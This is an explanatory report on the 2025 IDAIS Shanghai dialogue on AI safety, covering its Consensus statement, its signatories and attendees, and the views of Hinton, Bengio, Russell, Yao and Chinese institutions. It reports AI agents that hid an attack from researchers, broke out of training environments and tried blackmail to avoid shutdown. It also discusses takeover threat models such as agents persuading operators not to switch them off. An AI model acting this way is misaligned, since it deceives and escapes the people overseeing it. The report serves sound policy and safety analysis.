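# Who signed and who attended the Shanghai dialogue on AI safety of July 2025

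## The meeting, the statement and the list of names

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and then issue a joint statement. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its statement, the Shanghai Consensus, deals with the danger that advanced AI systems will deceive the people who build them and escape human control. Thirty-two people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a doctoral student in Zurich.

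The Consensus is not binding on any government or company. Any influence it has comes from its signatories, so it matters who they were, where they worked and whether they attended the meeting. The organisers documented the signatures well but the attendance poorly.

### Founders and hosts

Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and then dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Tsinghua AIR reported that the four brought more than 20 scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October. The organisers now date the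 meeting to 31 October, which is when CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Meetings in Beijing and Venice followed in 2024. The fifth meeting, after Shanghai, was in London, as Tsinghua University reported in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

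The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI. IDAIS reports that the forum's local partners for the Shanghai meeting were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute whose dean is Yao, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute directed by Zhou Bowen.

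### What the signatories endorsed

The Chinese title of the statement translates roughly as "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Human control is lost when people can no longer correct, stop or direct a system.

The signatories claimed that some of today's AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A system has the capability if it can get round a safeguard when given that task, and the propensity if it tends to do so without being asked. IDAIS says that the statement supports this claim with several examples and case studies.

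They were more cautious about the future. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Consensus, quotes a warning of growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". A signatory could therefore believe that current models sometimes resist oversight without believing that any has escaped it or certainly will.

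The signatories make three requests based on these claims. They want developers to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weak points) and monitoring before and after release. In their summary, the organisers write of "mandating" these steps, which implies a regulator, but they don't name one.

The signatories want the international community to set global red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do. These limits must be verifiable, so that outsiders can check whether a system or its developer has kept to them. Verification is the hard part, and the signatories propose an international body to coordinate it and align standards.

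They also ask for investment in systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. This is a request for research more than for rules, and it implies that the signatories do not think existing methods are good enough.

Several Chinese texts with similar names or dates are easy to confuse with the Consensus. One is the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which the Shanghai Municipal Government has posted in English. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it a year earlier, in July 2024, at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's state-backed annual AI event (Concordia AI, 2024). The Declaration is an official text with a much wider scope than the Consensus. Its first section is about promoting AI development, with safety to be ensured along the way.

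The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue ended. Its 13 proposals cover innovation, infrastructure and sustainability as well as safety. Some, such as shared platforms for safety testing, would be consistent with the Consensus. But the plan is part of official diplomacy, even if, as Concordia AI points out, it was issued in the conference's name and not directly by the central government.

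That same afternoon, several institutions released another document, a framework of voluntary safety commitments, at a WAIC session on AI development and safety, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025). The session's host was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The framework's signatories are companies, 22 of them according to Concordia AI, whereas the Consensus was signed by individuals.

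### The 32 names

The table below follows the organisers' list as it stood in March 2026, regrouped by place of work. Some job titles may differ slightly from those held in July 2025, because the organisers seem to keep one profile per person and reuse it for every meeting. Hinton, for example, appears as a Nobel Prize winner even under the Beijing meeting of March 2024, seven months before he won. Lu Chaochao is a research scientist on the organisers' list, but the participant list of a Singapore conference, SCAI (2025), gives his title in April 2025 as "Lead of Safe AI" at the same laboratory.

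| Name | Post | Kind of institution | Place of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrew Yao | Dean, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; dean of two Tsinghua University schools | Research institute and university | China |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Chair professor and dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | University | China |
| Fu Ying | None given; former vice minister of foreign affairs | Formerly government | China |
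| Xue Lan | Dean, Schwarzman College; director, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | University | China |
| Xu Wei | Principal investigator, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; professor, Tsinghua University | Research institute and university | China |
| He Tianxing | Principal investigator, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Research institute and university | China |
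| Gao Qiqi | Professor of international relations and public affairs, Fudan University | University | China |
| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | University | China |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | China |
| Fu Jie | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | China |
| Wei Kai | Director, AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State-affiliated think tank | China |
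| Hu Naying | Senior business executive, AI institute of CAICT | State-affiliated think tank | China |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Company | China |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | Company | China |
| Brian Tse | Founder and chief executive, Concordia AI | AI safety organisation | China |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto | University | Elsewhere |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; founder and scientific adviser, Mila | University and research institute | Elsewhere |
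| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | University | Elsewhere |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor of AI alignment and governance, Johns Hopkins University | University | Elsewhere |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | University | Elsewhere |
| Sam Bowman | Member of technical staff, Anthropic; associate professor, New York University | Company and university | Elsewhere |
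| Max Tegmark | Professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology; president, Future of Life Institute | University and non-profit | Elsewhere |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Director, AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, University of Cambridge | University | Elsewhere |
| Chen Xin | Doctoral student, ETH Zurich | University | Elsewhere |
| Dan Hendrycks | Executive director, Center for AI Safety; adviser to xAI and Scale AI | Non-profit, with company ties | Elsewhere |
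| Adam Gleave | Founder and chief executive, FAR.AI | Non-profit | Elsewhere |
| Fynn Heide | Executive director, Safe AI Forum | Non-profit | Elsewhere |
| Saad Siddiqui | Senior AI policy researcher, Safe AI Forum | Non-profit | Elsewhere |
| Isabella Duan | AI policy researcher, Safe AI Forum | Non-profit | Elsewhere |
| Dan Baer | None given | Not stated | Elsewhere |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | None given | Not stated | Elsewhere |
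| Maria Eitel | None given | Not stated | Elsewhere |

That makes 15 people at Chinese institutions and 17 elsewhere. The division is by workplace, not nationality, so Chen Xin in Zurich is among the 17. The organisers give no post for four people. Fu Ying is among the 15 because the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, identifies her as a former vice minister of foreign affairs and one of the leading figures in CnAISDA. Baer, Prud'homme and Eitel are among the 17 only because nothing on the list connects them with a Chinese institution, so their placement is less certain.

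Eight of the 32 people on the list hold posts at the hosts: Yao, Xu and He at the Qi Zhi Institute, Lu and Fu Jie at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Heide, Siddiqui and Duan at the Safe AI Forum. Five of the 15 people on the Chinese side are from Tsinghua University.

Press reports at the time gave a smaller number. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) says Hinton signed with "20 other experts", which would make 21. NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a trade publication's article posted on that platform, says he joined "over 20" experts on 25 July. Perhaps about 20 people signed on the last day and the rest added their names later; the organisers do not date individual signatures. Loose rounding is the simpler explanation. Chinese reports of such events often use "over 20". Tsinghua AIR used it for the guests at the first dialogue, and Secrss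 for the experts at the CnAISDA session. Pandaily may just have dropped the "over". Either way, 32 is the better number because anyone can count the names.

Five AI companies have ties to people on the list, some much closer than others. Zhu co-founded the Chinese start-up StepFun, and Tian runs RealAI, which is also Chinese. Bowman works at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, but does not lead it. Hendrycks works mainly at a non-profit and advises two American companies, Elon Musk's xAI and the data supplier Scale AI. Nobody on the list has a stated post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

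The organisers do not say whether the signatories signed for their employers or for themselves. They print each person's affiliation under the name, with no note that signatories acted in a personal capacity, but they also list no company or institution as a party to the text. The natural reading is that people signed as individuals. On that reading, Bowman's signature is evidence of Bowman's own views, and only a statement from Anthropic would show that the company accepts mandatory evaluations or an international verification body.

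### Signing and attending

In this report, a signatory is anyone on the organisers' list, and a participant is anyone whom a source reports as having attended. A person can be one without being the other. The two groups have differed since the first dialogue, where, according to Tsinghua AIR, only some of those present signed.

It also seems possible to sign a statement, and even to count as taking part, without attending in person. IDAIS includes Hinton among the scientists who worked on the Beijing statement in March 2024, and he is on the list of signatories for that meeting. But Concordia AI describes his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China. If that is right, he cannot have attended the Beijing meeting in person.

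The organisers name eight "prominent attendees" at the Shanghai meeting: Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhou, Fu Ying, Xue, Hadfield and Trager. All of them signed except Zhou. Concordia AI adds that its own chief executive, Tse, took part and signed. That makes eight signatories whose attendance is documented. Many of the other 24 probably attended too, including Heide, whose event it was, but the organisers' page has no full attendance list to check this against.

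Zhou's name is missing from the list of signatories, although his laboratory co-hosted the dialogue and two of its researchers signed. He was on a WAIC panel with Yao, Hadfield and Russell the day after the dialogue ended. The organisers do not explain the omission. Yao and Heide, who head the other two host organisations, both signed, so hosts were not abstaining as a rule. Perhaps the director of a state-backed laboratory has to be more careful than his staff about a text that makes demands on governments, but that is a guess, and the omission could also be a clerical error. It would be wrong to count him as a signatory because his colleagues signed, or to read the missing name as dissent.

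Bengio signed the statement, but the organisers do not name him among the attendees. The omission suggests that he was absent, since he is a founder of the series and a Turing Award winner, and the organisers list him first in their accounts of the Beijing and Venice dialogues. There is some evidence that he was in Shanghai that week. Concordia AI mentions a keynote speech by him at WAIC, and Secrss lists him among those attending the CnAISDA session on 26 July. But neither makes clear whether he appeared in person or by video, and both events took place after the dialogue had closed. He probably did not attend the dialogue, but the evidence is not conclusive.

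It is not known whether Zhang attended the Shanghai dialogue, and there is even less evidence in his case. He signed the statement, but the organisers do not name him as an attendee, and no report places him there or rules him out. The omission is again some evidence that he was absent, since the organisers did name him in their account of Venice. It is weaker evidence in his case, because their account of Beijing also omits him, although he signed that statement too.

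## Hinton, Bengio, Russell and other Western signatories

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are the best known of the 17 signatories who work outside China. All three think that people could lose control of advanced AI, and they held that view before the Shanghai dialogue. In 2023, for example, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the three explain the danger differently and have worked on different remedies.

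### Hinton

On 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue ended, Hinton gave a keynote speech at WAIC titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" He had used the same title in June for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture. The title refers to an advantage he thinks digital systems have over brains, which is that many copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their internal settings. This is far faster than people explaining things to each other in words.

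Hinton therefore expects AI to become more intelligent than people. The danger comes from what such a system would do to complete the tasks people give it. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he told the audience AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will want to survive and to achieve their goals, and will seek more control to achieve them. Nobody has to build in these aims, because an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and control over computers, money or people helps with almost any task. Hinton calls these intermediate aims subgoals.

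Hinton argues that a dangerous AI system much smarter than its operators would persuade them not to switch it off, about as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old.

Hinton compared the present situation to keeping a cute tiger cub as a pet. The owner has to be sure that it won't kill anyone when it grows up, and can either train it or get rid of it. Hinton said that people can't get rid of AI, which leaves training. The comparison illustrates well why harmless behaviour today is little comfort. It is weaker as an argument that AI is dangerous, because tigers are predators by nature and AI systems need not be, so that argument has to rest on the subgoals.

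Hinton proposes research into making AI benevolent. He has suggested that at least a third of computing resources should go toward keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. Zhao (2025), who interviewed him that December, summed up his proposal as a future "built not on dominance, but on care". In Shanghai he told Yicai, Jin and Qian's outlet, that each country should do this research separately and share the results with everyone.

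He thinks rival states would agree to this because "people cooperate when interests are aligned". Governments compete over trade, territory and weapons, but none of them wants to lose power to an AI system. A country that found a way to prevent a takeover would gain by sharing it, since a takeover that began abroad would threaten that country too. Doing the research separately would also let a laboratory publish a training method without handing over the model it used to test it.

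This reasoning is probably right about motives, but it assumes that states can separate safety knowledge from the knowledge they want to hide, and sometimes they can't. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which involves sensitive security information that could leak to the other side. The paper assesses four areas of safety research separately because the risks of cooperation differ between them. Alignment methods can be sensitive too, because a method that makes a system follow its developer's wishes more reliably would also make it a better product or weapon.

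A country could also publish a safe training method without using it. If the method made models slower to build or less capable, each country would have a reason to let the other use it instead, even if both feared a takeover. Hinton's argument explains why a country would share the method, but not why it would accept the drawbacks of using it.

Diplomacy since then is only a partial test of these proposals. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). That makes agreement on the Consensus's verifiable red lines look less likely. It matters less for Hinton's proposal, which requires publication but no treaty or inspectors. He is most likely to be right about research that takes few resources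 to apply and reveals little about a country's best models.

By then Hinton was also pressing governments to regulate AI. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluators to test models and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In November he sounded more willing to slow AI down, and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him firmly among those who want to do so. He told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic warns of the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument for carrying on in case China gets there first. He also said that far too little effort was going into the research he had asked for in Shanghai, on how people could "share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

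### Bengio

At a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, Bengio said that serious danger arises when an AI system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Removing any one of these conditions would remove the danger, so developers could stop making systems more capable, confine and monitor them, or get their goals right.

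He doesn't trust confinement on its own. He said that if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, it is "almost certain" that some systems will be smart enough to get through human defences. They might not need to break any software, because they could persuade a person to help. This is close to Hinton's point about the off switch.

Bengio's own research is therefore about goals. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but has no goals of its own. Developers could use it as a guardrail for ordinary agents, for instance by blocking an agent's next action if the Scientist AI estimates that the action is too likely to cause harm. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such systems. The governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million,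 according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

One practical problem is that customers want agents. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the introduction to a podcast interview, mentions newer work in which Bengio argues that developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees". Much depends on whether the guarantees still hold after that step, because the original design avoided acting on goals. Critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice, and they think it may come too late because leading models are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match. Bengio has an answer to the first criticism but partly concedes the second, saying that LawZero lacks time and people.

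Bengio signed the Consensus but probably did not attend the dialogue, and Concordia AI mentions his WAIC keynote only briefly, so there is little to report about what he said in Shanghai. The Consensus's call for systems that are safe by design closely matches his research.

Bengio's position in 2026 is easier to establish. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also calls for licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. The condition on training matters because a model can do damage before its release. Ma reports that AI agents had recently broken out of supposedly secure training environments.

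Bengio also told the Council that the race between AI companies is a result of their own choices and "not a law of nature". In October he took this argument to their employees in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He also writes that he played down the risks for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

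If cautious employees followed this advice, the companies would keep building with fewer of them on staff. So the advice is good only if those employees have little influence where they are or could do much more elsewhere. Bengio believes both, but outsiders can't easily check how much influence they have.

### Russell

Russell traces the danger to how developers specify goals. In what he calls the "standard model" of AI, a person sets an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview with him, gives his example of a laboratory robot that can only move around the building. Telling it to go to the lift is safe because people can foresee most of what it might do. A powerful system in the outside world has many more ways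 to reach its objective, and some may be terrible.

Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In Russell's account, the machine does what it was told, but the instruction left something out.

In the same interview Russell said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People had taken it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run, a position compatible with the statement he signed on ensuring alignment. His research centre works on an alternative called assistance games, in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. Because the machine might be wrong, it has a reason to ask before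 acting and to let people correct it.

During WAIC in July 2025, Russell spoke mostly about competition. *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025) reports that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to be first to create superintelligent machines. He said that AI which people can control and trust is "the only technology that has value". If so, the race makes little sense even for the winner, who would own a system that nobody could safely use. Russell also warned that investment in AI was so large that a bubble could burst without quick returns.

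Russell instead wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while they established safety protocols. The Consensus similarly calls for safety assurance from developers. When OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive, Russell said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

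This demand puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator would not have to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it. But it is hard to say what would count as proof. Tests can find faults but can't show that there are none, and a deceptive model might behave well during testing. If perfect alignment is unattainable, as Russell says, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as OpenAI itself did for GPT-6.1 Astra.

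### Is the fear of losing control justified?

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity within a few decades "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

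Huang is right about the number, since no established method produces it and Hinton has put it in different ways. In July 2025, for example, he gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, a broader outcome than extinction, within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). But the bus comparison does not need an exact figure, because a passenger who knew only that the chance was between 2 and 20 per cent would still stay off.

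The comparison leaves out what people would lose by not boarding. A passenger can wait for the next bus, but a society that gave up AI would lose benefits Hinton himself expects, such as new medical treatments. So his reply is a better argument for caution than for giving up AI altogether.

A more serious objection is that more intelligence would make AI safer, because a system clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. Hinton himself has described such a case, in which someone asks an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one, he said, would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

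Hinton answers that understanding people's wishes is different from caring about them. He thinks present systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they are given. He added that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, because that would be the way to get things done. The disagreement is therefore about what motivates a system, which greater intelligence does not determine.

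Hinton and Bengio point to recent incidents. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hinton's account, as reported by Ma, researchers had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. The agents cooperated with each other and hid their actions from the researchers. Bengio said at the UN that many independent experts have validated the behaviour, in reply to some people's suspicion that companies advertise such dangers as a marketing stunt.

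The concealment is the most telling detail because it suggests that the agents could represent what the researchers would object to and went ahead anyway, which is the gap between understanding and caring that Hinton describes. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will try to survive or to hold power permanently. The closest evidence for that is models' attempts to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, which Hinton cited in July 2025 against Yann LeCun, a more optimistic pioneer of the field. But researchers had built the test scenarios to provoke those attempts. The incidents therefore make it hard to deny that AI systems sometimes deceive people and escape confinement in pursuit of a task, but a permanent takeover is still an extrapolation.

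### Stop, slow down or build carefully

Other Western signatories emphasize different remedies. Tegmark wants a ban, and his Future of Life Institute was behind an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which more than 1,000 experts and public figures signed, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development could proceed safely and strong public support, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Requiring scientific consensus resembles Russell's burden of proof, but requiring public support goes further, because the public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe.

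*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks published in March 2025 with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes that states deter each other from racing for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects of any state that tries. This approach relies on rivals' fear of each other, whereas Hinton expects them to cooperate because they all fear AI. Hendrycks could still want the verification that the Consensus proposes, since a state can't deter a project it doesn't know about.

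Bowman works at a company that builds these systems. Hinton asked Kennedy to choose between joining a company like Anthropic, in the hope that the most careful developer gets there first, and trying to slow everyone down. Bowman's job suggests that he sees value in doing safety research at the companies that build the models. Bengio's letter is addressed to people in Bowman's position.

Hadfield and Trager have worked on the institutions that any of these plans would need. Hadfield has proposed that governments set safety targets and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Trager has proposed that an international body certify whole countries on their AI regulation, and that other countries restrict trade in AI products with those that fail. Either design is compatible with the Consensus, because the organisers' summary proposes an international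 body without specifying its powers.

The summary also leaves the pace of development open. It sets out what developers should do to show that their systems are safe, but not whether they should pause in the meantime or what should happen if they fail. Tegmark and Bowman could both sign without one having to persuade the other, Tegmark because a global red line might one day prohibit superintelligence, and Bowman because rigorous evaluation is part of building carefully.

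Even one person can hold several of these positions. Hinton signed the call for a ban in October 2025, spoke of steering rather than braking in September 2026, and wanted to slow down two months later. These views are compatible if the ban applies only to superintelligence and regulators steer everything short of it. The signatories would have to choose between their positions if developers seriously tried and failed to prove that a more powerful system was safe. In Tegmark's view, development would then have to stop. A researcher at an AI company might instead conclude that the safety work needed more time, and perhaps a better model to work on.

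## Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The best-known Chinese figures at the dialogue also think that people could lose control of advanced AI. Most of them have close ties to the Chinese state, and they tend to discuss safety together with economic development.

### Andrew Yao

Yao is a theorist of computation, and his worry about AI comes from his field. He was born in Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. His undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, supplies graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025).

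During WAIC in July 2025, Yao said that artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was arriving faster than expected. He said this made safety more important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). For example, a computer scientist can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order and calculate the most steps it will need. A language model answers questions using billions of numbers adjusted in training until its answers look good, rather than rules that someone wrote. Developers can test the model but can't prove how it will answer the next question.

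*姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具* (Hu, 2026) reports on a lecture Yao gave at WAIC in July 2026. He argued that an AI system, however much data it has, is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It therefore can't solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Yao said that understanding such limits is crucial to keeping AI safe and controllable.

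The limits also apply to the people checking an AI system. A related theorem rules out any general method for predicting from a program's code how it will behave. Guarantees are still possible for programs designed to be checkable, which is a good argument for the Consensus's research on systems that are safe by design. But the halting problem is little protection against AI, since a system can deceive an operator without solving it. Yao's other example, that common encryption methods can resist any AI attack, depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

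His tone has become milder. At WAIC in 2024 he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026), he listed three risks at a closed workshop two years later: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The last presumably means that people who rely on AI will become worse at thinking for themselves. *知名院士，发出警醒* (China Newsweek, 2026) reports that on the same day he told a public audience that AI could produce surprising results in almost any field, and that even Tsinghua would have to adapt quickly to stay at the front.

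This probably reflects the occasions more than a change of mind. Yao signed the Consensus between the two conferences, and loss of control was still on his list in 2026. The clearer change is that he now makes specific proposals. He wants countries to share standards and use open methods whose results others can reproduce. His team at Tsinghua builds safety benchmarks and automated tests for advanced models.

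### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang, a former president of Baidu, came to AI safety from industry. He was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, the assessment of AI's capabilities and risks that Bengio led. His views on extreme risk and safety spending are clearest in the statement he signed at the first dialogue in 2023. Its signatories warned that uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

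A third of the budget is a lot to ask, and Zhang knew from Baidu how a technology company sets one. But he made the demand jointly with others, so it doesn't show what he would have proposed alone.

How close a developer comes to spending a third on safety also depends on what counts as safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments, which mainly check for politically sensitive content. A Chinese developer could get much closer to a third by counting that work and its ordinary cybersecurity, without doing any research on loss of control. Western companies could do something similar with content moderation. Nobody could check whether a developer had met a spending target without an agreed definition of safety.

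### Xue Lan and Fu Ying

Xue is a scholar of public policy and an external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. His concern with human control of AI predates the dialogues. In 2021 he chaired an advisory body of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI, including that it always remain under human control. In 2024 he, Yao, Bengio and others warned in the journal *Science* of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

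Xue also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it whether or not it has contributed. This supports Hinton's view that rivals have a reason to cooperate, although each may still be tempted to leave the work to the others. Xue has responded in practice by building regular contact between national AI safety institutes.

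Fu approaches AI safety as a diplomat. She was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of China's foreign ministry and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on AI principles that included safety and controllability.

In a February 2025 article for the *South China Morning Post*, Fu raised concerns about current AI applications and future systems. She wrote that "few can see much promise" in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tensions continued, and she urged the leading AI powers to treat catastrophic risks separately from their rivalry.

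American policy was moving the other way. Vice President JD Vance had just told the Paris AI Action Summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In March the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid other contact, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) expects its unclear boundaries to discourage researchers. Fu was right that politics gets in the way of safety work, but an appeal to rise above geopolitics doesn't address American officials' concern that technical cooperation could improve Chinese systems with military uses.

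### CnAISDA

Xue and Fu have both presented the CnAISDA network as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its eight members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Qi Zhi Institute. The network's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues found that it had no staff or budget of its own.

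CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025, at an event in Paris alongside the summit. Guangming Online's *"人工智能技术及其应用进展"专题边会在巴黎举行* reports that Xue chaired the event, Yao gave the keynote speech, and their two institutes organised it. Tsinghua's governance institute, which Xue heads, also gives February 2025 in Paris as the official launch. Other dates are in circulation because a website with the same Chinese name existed by September 2024, and that month Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned such a network. CnAISDA's own website was also online a few days before the Paris event.

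Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues attribute CnAISDA to a small group of "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until a government adopts it. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and in 2023 several of them signed warnings with Western colleagues. That November, at a summit in England to which Britain had invited China, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which gave the Chinese experts a model to follow.

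In June 2024, Tegmark's remarks at a conference of the Beijing Academy prompted several Chinese panellists to support the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be competing for the role, and a network meant the government did not have to choose between them.

A less flattering explanation is that China wanted to take part in global discussions, and Singer and colleagues themselves think this was the main reason for the government's support. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Both explanations can be true. The experts' influence explains why CnAISDA deals with catastrophic risks at all, when France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without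 mentioning loss of control. The government's diplomatic aims explain why CnAISDA has no power over Chinese developers.

Elmgren and colleagues name seven leading figures in the CnAISDA network. Five of them signed the Consensus: Fu, Yao, Xue, Xu Wei and Wei Kai. The other two are Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen.

### Zhou Bowen and the 45-degree law

Zhou attended the dialogue but is not listed as a signatory. His views are still well documented, because he has based a research programme at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on them.

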